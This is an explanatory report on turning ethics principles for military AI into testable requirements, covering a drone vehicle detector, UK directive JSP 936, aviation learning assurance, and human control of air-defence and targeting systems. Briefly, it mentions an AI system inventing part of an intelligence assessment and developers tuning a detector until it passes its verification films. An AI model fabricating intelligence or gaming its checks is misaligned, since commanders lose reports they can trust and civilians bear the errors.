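Only about a third of the alerts are real. Civilian objects outnumber armoured vehicles by 99 to 1, so a small percentage of them still produces more alerts than nearly all the armoured vehicles do. The share changes with the mix of traffic, although the detector stays the same:

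| Armoured vehicles per 1,000 objects | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 20 | 5% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |

The mix of objects in the last row could easily occur in a test set, though not on a real road. JSP 936 notes that developers may need to over-represent rare objects in their data so that the model learns to recognise them. That makes sense for training, but if the test footage has the same mix, the supplier can truthfully report that 98% of alerts were real, while the analyst will find that two-thirds of the alerts in real use are false. A requirement about the share of real alerts therefore has to state the mix of objects it assumes.

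A requirement also has to define what counts as one trial. A camera that films a parked tank for 20 seconds at 25 images a second produces 500 images of it. A supplier that counted each image as a trial could claim thousands of successful detections from a dozen vehicles. Counting each vehicle once per flight prevents this.

Even well-chosen rates describe performance only under the test conditions. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) argues that buyers need evidence about robustness, distribution shift and performance in changing conditions as well as a fixed test score. The detector's rates should therefore hold in each important part of the ODD, such as low winter sun, not only on average.

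### Choosing the threshold

A detector of this kind gives each object a score, and marks it if the score is above a cut-off. Moving the cut-off exchanges one kind of error for the other. Again with 10 armoured vehicles among 1,000 objects, three settings might perform as follows:

| Setting | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Vehicles missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
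| Sensitive | 95% | 2% | 0.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Middle | 90% | 0.5% | 1 | 5 | 65% |
| Strict | 80% | 0.1% | 2 | 1 | 89% |

Engineers cannot identify the best setting on technical grounds alone. People in a missed vehicle may ambush a patrol, and a false alert may contribute to an attack on a bus if the analyst also makes a mistake.

JSP 936 requires projects to define performance targets for the operating context and to demonstrate that the system meets them, with confidence proportionate to the risk of failure. If the AI replaces or assists an existing method, the project must also consider that method's targets. If those are still acceptable, the directive suggests that the new system could be "Globally At Least Equivalent". It does not explain the phrase, but French railway engineers have long used a similar rule, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable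 existing one, so some risks may rise if others fall.

That allowance requires somebody to weigh the risks against each other. Suppose analysts without the detector find 90% of armoured vehicles and wrongly flag 1% of other objects. Per 1,000 objects, the sensitive setting finds half a vehicle more than they do and adds about ten false alerts. It is at least equivalent to the analysts only if missing a vehicle is at least about 20 times as bad as raising a false alert. Comparing analysts alone with analysts using the detector would be fairer, but it needs the same kind of weighting. An army that has never tested its analysts has nothing to compare the detector with, so it should first test them on the same footage.

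If nobody senior chooses the weighting, a programmer will choose it by setting the cut-off, perhaps to get the best score on a benchmark. Taddeo and colleagues call this sort of thing "ethics devolution": an institution leaves employees to settle moral questions for which they may lack the expertise and resources. A written record makes it harder to do unnoticed. For the detector it could be quite short:

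*We chose the middle setting. Compared with the sensitive setting, it misses one armoured vehicle in ten instead of one in twenty, and it cuts false alerts by three-quarters. The brigade commander accepted the extra misses because ground patrols also watch these roads. We will review the choice if the patrols stop.*

The last sentence is useful because the reason for the choice may disappear long before the software does.

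### How an ethics board would interpret "reliable"

Taddeo and colleagues propose a three-step method for such choices. An independent board first picks a *level of abstraction*, meaning which features of a thing to examine and which to ignore. An engineer studying a car's aerodynamics looks at its shape and weight, while a buyer may look at its colour. For an AI system, Taddeo and colleagues suggest looking at the stages of its life, who is accountable for each stage, and which ethical risks can arise there. Their example has six stages: procurement, design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. Using too few stages can hide risks, while using too many makes the guidance unwieldy.

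The board then *elicits requirements* by asking what each principle is meant to protect. The authors borrow this approach from courts that interpret constitutions by their purpose. They reject a literal reading because it can defeat a principle's aim, and they see little use in asking what the drafters intended, since no parliament enacted these principles. Under a purpose-based reading, "reliable" covers the bus passengers as well as the analyst, although the word refers to neither. Before a system moves from procurement to design, the board might require an analysis of ethical risks and ways to reduce them, a cost-benefit analysis, and procedures for people to override the system.

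In the last step, *balancing*, the board decides which principle gives way when two conflict, and under what conditions. It can express the result as a tolerance threshold, which sets how strictly a project must meet a requirement. The board might tolerate a supplier's secrecy about its model in software that orders spare parts but not in software that guides weapons, where unclear responsibility has much worse consequences.

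The method does not produce an engineering specification. A tolerance threshold of this kind is a degree of strictness and need not have a unit. An auditor can confirm that a project has written a risk analysis, but two auditors may disagree about whether its measures are effective, much as two testers disagreed about whether the truck was "governable". Taddeo and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their article does not cover how to implement or verify the requirements, partly because both depend on an organisation's internal policies.

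The method fits the seven steps quite well. A board could decide that missing a vehicle is 20 times as bad as a false alert, or that no weighting justifies marking ambulances more often than other vehicles. Engineers could then turn either decision into a cut-off and a trial.

### Where JSP 936 loses the trace

JSP 936 gives engineers more direction than the three-step method does, using "must" for obligations and "should" for good practice. Projects must define performance targets and carry out a hazard analysis. They should also say how they will demonstrate each requirement and what measure of performance would be acceptable, but this is not compulsory. A project could therefore follow every compulsory rule and still choose how to demonstrate each requirement after seeing the early results.

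The directive contains no performance figures, so every project has to set its own.

Engineers traditionally divide software requirements into high-level ones, which specify what the software should do, and low-level ones, which specify how. The warning about a frozen picture is a simple example. The high-level requirement is that the software shall warn the analyst within 2 seconds of the last new image. The low-level requirement is that it shall compare the time of the latest image with the clock ten times a second and show a warning when the gap exceeds 1.8 seconds. A few lines of code implement this, and a reviewer can trace the requirement to the code and back.

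There is no such low-level requirement for recognising an armoured vehicle, because the detector learned to do it from examples. Training adjusted a very large number of internal values, and no reviewer can identify the ones that implement "mark armoured vehicles". JSP 936 says traceability is often lost at this level, in both directions, which makes it difficult to ensure that the software has met the system's requirements.

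Under the directive, projects should trace requirements in the ordinary way wherever they can. For learned behaviour, they must provide a partial substitute by showing that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet "the intent" of the high-level requirement. That requirement must also describe the operating context, including the distribution of the training and test data. The directive also states that major and higher-risk systems need a recorded argument for using AI instead of another approach.

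"Meeting the intent" is a looser standard than a link from a requirement to a line of code, and the directive does not specify how much evidence would be enough. Some engineers doubt that any amount could replace that link. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that the classical approach requires a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave, an understanding that experts consider infeasible for machine learning.

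Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow systematically reviewed the directive's requirements in *AI Assurance in UK Defence: Challenges in Operationalising JSP 936* (June 2026) to assess how practical they are. They found eight areas of difficulty, including whether evidence and arguments are adequate, how to manage evidence, and how people and AI interact. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they concluded that the directive provides a foundation for governance but needs better methods, guidance and organisational capabilities to work in practice. They relied on a close reading of the text, so their findings show where projects are likely to struggle but not how often.

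The ministry would probably agree with much of this. In its cover note, it calls the directive an "aiming point" because many supporting tools were still in development, and it tells projects that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. Its Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to design AI and provide evidence for it.

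The directive requires projects to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", but *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that this has not yet led to concrete contract terms. Civilian government has a similar gap. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, finds that British and EU rules call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to suppliers and public bodies.

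### What aviation does about the lost trace

Aviation has relied on traceability for decades. Under DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), its main standard for ordinary aircraft software, developers link each system requirement to high-level requirements, then to low-level requirements, code and tests. For more critical software, they also measure which parts of the code run during tests based on the requirements. If a part never runs, a test or requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for.

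This check reveals very little about a typical neural network, which is what object detectors usually use. Every image passes through the same calculations, so processing a single picture of an empty field may run all the code. The network uses learned values to distinguish a bus from a tank, and the check does not examine those values.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides by a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE for a meeting with US regulators, describes the gap in similar terms. People design traditional software so that other people can understand and audit it, whereas the machine develops the detailed design of a learned model, and nobody can trace that design directly to what the aircraft needs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) made much the same point to Asian and Pacific regulators in September, saying that a model's behaviour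 "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it.

Both organisations therefore extend requirements to the data and the training. EASA calls its version *learning assurance*, which is planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on data that was not used to train it. Developers also use the ODD to decide which data to collect. If the detector has to work at heights from 500 to 1,500 metres, the training footage must cover that range.

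Consider the hazard that the detector marks a bus. The high-level requirement limits how often it may do so. Under learning assurance, that requirement leads to another one, with invented numbers:

*The training footage shall include at least 300 different buses from the region of use, filmed with the drone's own model of camera, across all the heights and light conditions in the ODD.*

An inspector can check this by looking at the data, and the army can follow the link in both directions. If the army sends the drone to a country with different buses, it knows which footage to replace and which trials to repeat.

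The link between a requirement and training data is weaker than the link between a requirement and code in DO-178C. A line of code implements its requirement, but footage of 300 buses only makes the detector more likely to learn to recognise buses. If the crew filmed them all in the morning, the detector could instead learn to identify buses by a shadow on the left. Developers still need to test the trained model on separate footage, which supports a statistical claim about buses in general.

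EASA requires developers to define an operational design domain (ODD) but gives them little guidance on how to write one, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes its own method.

The new standard has taken a long time. The US-based SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, formed their joint committee in 2019. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021) set out the shortcomings of existing standards. The committee's first ballot on the new text ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December and a meeting on 7 December. Supporting information and examples are due in June 2027.

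EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and in June 2026 it released a draft third issue of its technical guidance, with comments due by 12 August. A ministry that wants to borrow from aviation now would have to work largely from drafts and earlier guidance.

It should also notice how cautious those drafts are. The 2025 version of ED-324 covers only supervised learning, in which people label the examples, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. Developers cannot use it for software above level C on aviation's scale, which runs from E for no safety effect up to A for catastrophe. Level C is for failures that could reduce safety margins or cause injuries but that engineers do not expect to kill anyone. A detector whose mistakes could lead directly to a fatal strike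 would fall outside such a limit. The committee says it set the limit to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

### The detector's specification

Once the team has chosen a cut-off and can trace the data, it can replace "reliable" with a specification. The ODD stays as described, the expected mix is 10 armoured vehicles per 1,000 objects, and testers count each object once per flight. They must show with 95% confidence that the system meets the percentages for marking objects, which determines how much footage they need.

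| Hazard | The detector shall... | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst reports a civilian vehicle because the detector marked it | mark no more than 0.5% of objects that are not armoured vehicles, and no more than 0.5% of buses, of tractors and of ambulances, each counted separately | Flights over ordinary traffic; people outside the development team label the objects |
| An armoured vehicle goes unnoticed | mark at least 90% of armoured vehicles within 5 seconds of their coming into view, and at least 80% of those under camouflage nets | Flights over vehicles parked in places unknown to the supplier |
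| False alerts wear down the analyst's attention | raise no more than 10 false alerts an hour in 95% of flight hours | Full-length shifts with working analysts |
| Someone uses the detector outside its ODD | stop marking and warn the analyst within 10 seconds of meeting darkness, snow or fog | Footage from night, winter and fog |
| The picture freezes and the analyst assumes the road is empty | warn the analyst within 2 seconds of the last new image | Deliberate camera faults on a test bench |

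Buses, tractors and ambulances have separate limits because an average can hide a serious fault. If 20 of the 990 civilian objects are buses and the detector marks one bus in five, that adds only four false alerts, or 0.4% of the civilian objects. A detector with no other false alerts would meet the overall limit while regularly presenting bus passengers as a military target.

The camouflage figure is lower because the team thinks it can't reach 90%, which is another trade-off to record. The specification should also include the data requirement for buses and similar ones for the other vehicles. JSP 936 requires separate data for training, testing and verification, and an independent team should use the verification data to check the final model. Otherwise the developers could keep adjusting the detector until it passed on those films.

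Some of these requirements may be wrong. For example, ten false alerts an hour may be too many for a tired analyst, and the full-shift trials are partly meant to test this. If it is too many, the team would lower the limit and choose the cut-off again.

### Principles that have no number

Critics can fairly object that some of the most important principles are not quantities. International law prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but there is no agreed unit for measuring both. Dignity is even harder to quantify. Some opponents of autonomous weapons argue that a machine should never select a person to be killed, even if it makes no mistakes, and a lower false-alarm rate does not answer that objection. A project may also concentrate on the principles that have thresholds and neglect the others.

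These are good reasons not to invent a "dignity score". They do not prevent a team from separating what testers can measure, what a procedure can secure and what somebody has to judge:

| Concern | Testers can measure | A procedure can secure | Somebody must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How many vehicles the detector misses | A new trial after each software update | Whether one miss in ten is acceptable |
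| Bias | False alerts for each type of civilian vehicle | Advice from people who know the region's traffic | How to share the remaining risk between groups |
| Responsibility | Whether the log identifies who confirmed each alert | Confirmation by a named analyst before a report goes out | Whether the analyst acted reasonably |
| Proportionality | Whether estimates of the number of people nearby are too low | A written assessment of harm and advantage before a strike | Whether the expected harm is excessive |
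| Dignity | Whether the detector ever marks a person on foot | Approval by ministers before anyone adds that function | Whether a machine should help select people at all |

Measurement can help a commander judge proportionality but can't replace that judgement. If software regularly counts three people near a vehicle when there are five, every commander who relies on it will underestimate the harm. Testers can find that error, and engineers may be able to correct it. The commander still has to decide whether an attack that endangers five people is justified.

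Procedural requirements are only partly testable. An auditor can check that a commander completed the written assessment before a strike, and perhaps that it took longer than 20 seconds, but neither check shows that the commander thought carefully. Procedures are still worth having because they give people time and information to make a decision and leave a record that others can question. However, a project should not report a completed form as proof that an attack was proportionate.

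Once someone has made a judgement, it can also lead to firm requirements. If ministers decide that no machine should help select individual people, engineers can build the detector without a category for people, and testers can fail it if it marks a pedestrian. The test checks whether the detector complies with a decision that ministers made for the sake of dignity, but it does not measure dignity itself.

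The specification should also list the remaining judgements, which have no threshold, and name who makes each one. JSP 936 calls for teams to balance its principles case by case, and it makes a senior officer in each defence organisation answerable for identifying and managing the risks when ethics and military needs conflict. For the detector, one entry might concern a road that both armoured vehicles and ambulances use to reach a town with a hospital. A false-alarm rate cannot settle whether to fly there, so the entry would specify that the brigade commander decides each week, after written advice from a lawyer, and that the analysts on duty receive the reasons.

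## Specifying human control over the use of force

The specification for the drone's detector relies on an analyst to check each mark before reporting a vehicle. The equivalent safeguard for a weapon is a person who must approve each attack, which soldiers and engineers call having a *human in the loop*. If the weapon starts attacks itself while a person watches and can stop them, the human is *on the loop*. The difference matters most when the person doesn't respond, because a weapon with a human in the loop won't fire, while one with a human on the loop will.

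"Human in the loop" is a weak requirement because a supplier could meet it by giving a tired corporal a screen and a button. The corporal may have three seconds to decide and see only a red symbol marked "hostile". He may also not feel free to refuse, because he would have to explain the deaths to an inquiry if he wrongly overruled the machine, whereas few people would blame him for following its recommendation.

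More time does not help if the information is wrong. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. An officer reviewing that target by its label alone would have had no reason to object.

### Judgement, control and supervision

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a human operator to be in the loop, as *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out. Michael Horowitz was the official in charge of updating the directive under President Biden. In June 2026, a Pentagon official nonetheless told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

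The directive requires that designs allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A commander can exercise judgement well before the shot, by deciding to launch a weapon against a known type of target in a known area. At the UN weapons talks in 2016, US diplomats explained why they preferred "judgment" to "control". An operator, they said, might control every part of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgement by reflexively approving whatever it recommends. The same objection applies to requiring an operator to press a button.

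British policy is based on "meaningful human control", a phrase popularised by the campaign group Article 36 in 2013. The Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936 says people exercise this control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because compliance depends on how a system does its job rather than what the job is. It thinks designers can probably give people meaningful control over most concepts by changing the system or the wider systems around it. That makes human control an engineering problem, but the directive provides no way to measure whether control is meaningful.

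In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that attack people or whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict. The treaty would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons, the duration, area and scale of their use, and the situations in which forces use them. It would also require human supervisors who can step in and switch the weapons off in time.

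| | US directive | UK policy | ICRC position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Appropriate levels of judgement | Meaningful control through involvement that suits the context | Effective supervision and timely intervention |
| Must a person approve every attack? | No | Not in every case | Not in every case |
| Autonomous weapons that target people | Possible after review | Possible, case by case | Banned |
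| Limits on area and time | Must match the commander's intentions | Case by case | Required by treaty |

The ICRC's position would be the easiest for an engineer to work with because area and duration can be measured, although "timely" still lacks a number. The meaning of the American and British phrases depends on how officials apply them in particular cases, which are mostly secret, so a designer cannot check how "appropriate" was interpreted before. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

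Human Rights Watch (2023) objects more fundamentally that the directive is an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of these weapons, however officials apply it. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, treat meaningful human control as one safeguard to combine with design constraints and oversight throughout a system's life.

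### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. In early December, the latest public version was still the one from January 2023.

The memorandum gives little indication of the human role in the new version. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The definition sets no time limit, so switching off a missile battery after it has shot down a friendly aircraft counts as corrective action.

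A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defence secretary how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. Gallego (2026) wrote that the existing procedures ensure that weapons have geographical limits, let people stop an attack and resist enemy manipulation, and that a hasty revision could weaken these safeguards. He also wrote that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians so that the ally would close its bases to US forces. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should write the human role into law.

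Several members of Congress have tried to specify human control in law. The Senate's defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but like the directive, it leaves the phrase undefined. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The House Armed Services Committee's version would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that extension a "big change".

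The Pentagon's autonomy directive covers weapons, but much military AI only advises the people who choose targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the current definitions.

Those were committee drafts. The later text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, has a section on standards for networked autonomous weapons against small drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is setting up this command and wants it in initial operation by 1 October 2027. The designers of the command's weapons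 will need numerical requirements for human control, regardless of which adjective the new directive uses to describe that control.

### A 32-second timeline

Some of those numbers follow from distance and speed. Suppose the radar at an air base detects an object 12 km away, closing at 300 metres per second, and the base must fire an interceptor before the object comes within 2.4 km.

- Distance available: 12,000 − 2,400 = 9,600 m
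- Time available: 9,600 ÷ 300 = 32 seconds
- Detection, data link and display: 15 seconds
- Left for the operator: 17 seconds
- With five objects at once: 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4 seconds each

Whether 3.4 seconds is enough depends on how well people judge at that pace, which the army can measure. Testers sit trained operators in front of recorded tracks and make some of the machine's recommendations wrong on purpose. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

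| Time per object | Wrong recommendations refused | Correct recommendations refused |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 15% | 12% |
| 8 seconds | 80% | 5% |
| 15 seconds | 90% | 4% |

The right-hand column is essential because an operator who refused every tenth recommendation without looking would catch 10% of the errors, but would also let 10% of real missiles through. At 3 seconds, the operators in the table do little better. Supervision is nominal when people refuse correct recommendations about as often as wrong ones, because their approval then adds delay but no judgement.

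Suppose the base requires operators to refuse at least 75% of wrong recommendations and at most 5% of correct ones. They then need 8 seconds per object, and 17 seconds is enough for two. The threshold follows: a person approves each shot as long as no more than two objects per operator arrive together. It moves with the speed of the attack:

| Closing speed | Time left for the operator | Each of five objects | Objects one operator can judge |
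|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s (a slow drone) | 177 seconds | 35 seconds | 22 |
| 150 m/s | 49 seconds | 9.8 seconds | 6 |
| 300 m/s | 17 seconds | 3.4 seconds | 2 |
| 600 m/s | 1 second | 0.2 seconds | 0 |

Spacing also matters. If five objects travelling at 300 m/s appear six seconds apart, one operator can judge them all, finishing the last with one second to spare.

The base can also give operators more time. A radar with a range of 15 km adds 10 seconds, which is enough for a third object. Cutting the link and display delay from 15 seconds to 7 also allows a third. A second operator with a separate screen doubles the number of objects to four. Whether human approval is possible therefore depends partly on the radar, the network and the staffing budget, and an advisory body should ask about all three before it accepts that approval is impossible.

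If the battery fires unless somebody stops it, the delay before a stop order takes effect also reduces the 17 seconds available. A two-second delay leaves 15 seconds, which is enough for the operator to judge only one object properly.

### The Patriot crews of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews supervised the Patriot, a largely automatic American air defence missile system, in crowded airspace. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A day later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

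In 2004, the British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado reported several causes. The Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just Iraq's. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery also lacked the communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture of the sky. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused more on recognising generic threats than on spotting false alarms.

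A minute is long compared with the time available at the air base, so time pressure alone cannot explain the mistake. A crew member was in charge of the launch but had little information on the screen that could contradict the computer.

The US Army then kept its launchers on standby, so a battery could not fire until someone made them ready. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a crew on 2 April saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile and received an order to bring the launchers to ready. The system fired because it was in automatic mode. The people involved thought they were only preparing to shoot, but the order had removed the last human step before firing.

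In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, found that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. The Board counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 flights for each missile. At that ratio, even a tiny rate of false alarms eventually produces a wrong target. But the Board also noted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design, and the Patriots did engage all nine missiles.

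### Experiments on trusting the machine

Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine's advice over other evidence *automation bias*. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by having students do a simplified flying task. Some students had only gauges, while others also had a computer that alerted them to problems. When the computer failed to raise an alert, the students using it missed 41% of the problems shown on the gauges, compared with 3% for students without it.

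Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest military-themed test of automation bias, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice, which they were told came from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too readily, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers follow the same curve, a half-day introductory course could leave operators worse at supervising than no course. However, the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and no lives depended on their answers.

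In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues simulated a decision closer to the real one. More than 500 participants saw brief images of targets in a simulated drone mission, decided which were enemies, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. They changed their minds in most cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

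Professionals do better, but they too sometimes follow bad AI advice. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure*, Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate how much of a tissue sample was tumour, with and without AI. The AI improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate after receiving bad advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), 44 doctors with AI training diagnosed written cases with a chatbot's help. One group received advice with errors planted in half of it and scored about 73%, against 85% for doctors who received sound advice.

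None of these studies tested missile crews, and the share of people who follow bad advice varies so much between them that no army can rely on their figures. An army has to test its own operators on its own screens, with deliberately planted errors. How often those errors appear also matters, because doctors who meet a mistake in every second case have reason to stay alert, while an air defence crew may go months without one.

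Airports test their screeners during ordinary shifts with software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, and supervisors record how many the screeners find. An air defence unit could test its operators the same way, on a training console or with its launchers disconnected.

### When waiting costs lives

An approval rule can also lead to deaths if approval takes too long. In the air base example, one operator can properly judge only two of five missiles, so if the battery must wait for approval, the other three may reach the people it is supposed to protect. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's automatic gun for shooting down missiles was on standby and never fired.

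Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for policy attention to autonomous weapons but grants that there is a serious case for them, because AI shortens the time from observing to acting in ways that affect who wins an engagement. Human approval also does not guarantee a good decision. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. They believed a fighter was diving at them, although their own system had recorded the aircraft climbing. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his experience as a US Army Ranger in a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan to argue for human judgement, without claiming that it is infallible.

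A rule that a person must approve every shot is probably wrong for defence against very fast attacks. Britain's 2022 policy makes this point with the example of a warship whose defences may have to fire on hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react. Directive 3000.09 likewise exempts some supervised defences of crewed ships and bases from its senior review.

People can still decide beforehand what the weapon may do. For the air base, the commander's order might read:

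*For the next 30 minutes, the battery may fire without further approval at objects in the northern sector that fly below 500 metres, faster than 250 metres per second and towards the base. It shall ask about everything else.*

The limits on area, duration and target type reflect a judgement the commander made with more than 3.4 seconds to think, a map of friendly flights and perhaps a lawyer present. The half-hour limit requires someone to reassess the situation before the next group of aircraft returns.

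The people who wrote the Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile had plenty of time, but the Tornado, a friendly jet, still met them. A commander should therefore know what else meets the criteria before signing the order. Testers can check recordings of friendly and civilian flights against the criteria and count the matches. If one flight in 10,000 matches, a campaign with 41,000 flights would put about four friendly aircraft at risk.

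Such an order also depends on facts that can change within the half-hour, so the machine needs conditions under which it must stop and request an operator's input. The directive already sets a general rule that a weapon must end an attack or seek further operator input if it cannot complete the attack within the time and area its commander intended. For the base, the conditions might include a transponder reply of any kind, a track near a civilian air route, or an object that the computer has reclassified in the past ten seconds. The engineers must separately decide what the battery does if it requests input while the link is down.

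### Deadlines that headquarters sets

A headquarters planning air strikes can mostly set its own pace, unlike a crew defending against an incoming missile, although some targets move. The argument about lives lost to delay is therefore weaker for planned strikes, because a fixed target such as a building can usually be struck an hour later.

AI is greatly increasing that pace. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House committee in May that the department had cut the time it takes to synchronise targeting in the Middle East, with four times as many users of its tools. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers presumably shared the approvals, so the figure does not show that anyone judged a target in 86 seconds.

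At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control over decisions made with AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) emphasizes authentication, which requires more of an officer than approval does. To authenticate a target, somebody has to check it against a source other than the one that proposed it. Such a check might have caught the outdated entry for the school. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* describes how an AI system could invent part of an intelligence assessment, which then feeds a recommendation that somebody approves in seconds.

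David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the 1991 Gulf War air campaign, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the decision to strike and AI that controls it. The distinction is sensible, but an organisation chart won't show which role AI plays in a headquarters. If officers approve 99.9% of recommendations, and approve planted errors at the same rate, the software controls the decision in practice.

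A headquarters, unlike the air base, can require a minimum review time and an independent source for each target, and cap the number of targets an officer may approve in a shift. If an officer needs 20 minutes to check a target against fresh imagery, 1,000 targets take 333 hours of work, or about 42 officers on eight-hour shifts. A commander with only ten such officers can approve 240 targets a day or find more officers. Some commanders would reasonably object that a slower first day gives the enemy time to fire back, and the headquarters should weigh that risk openly when it sets the cap.

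All of this requires records. When reporters and others pressed the Pentagon about civilian deaths in strikes in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press.

### Human control as a list of requirements

For the air base, "appropriate levels of human judgment" could become the following requirements, which apply whenever the commander's advance order does not. The figures are again invented.

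| What to specify | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | The operator shall have at least 8 seconds per object after the display is complete | Timed exercises at the highest expected speed |
| Information | The screen shall show speed, height, transponder reply, nearby air routes and the reason for the classification | Operators explain their decisions using the screen alone |
| Simultaneous decisions | No operator shall have more than two objects awaiting a decision | Exercises with five or more objects |
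| Stop order | A stop order shall take effect within 1 second | Measurements on the real network, under load |
| Planted errors | Operators shall refuse at least 75% of wrong recommendations and at most 5% of correct ones | Errors inserted at random in ordinary shifts, about one in a hundred |
| When the machine must ask | The battery shall request approval for any object with a transponder reply or near an air route | Replays of recorded civilian and friendly flights |
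| Freedom to refuse | Commanders shall not penalise a refusal that the operator could justify from the screen | Interviews and a review of what followed each refusal |

The figures depend on one another. The stop order has a limit of 1 second because the operator needs the other 16 of the 17 seconds to judge two objects at 8 seconds each. If a new display takes 3 seconds longer to load, the operator has time to judge only one object, and the rule on simultaneous decisions has to change.

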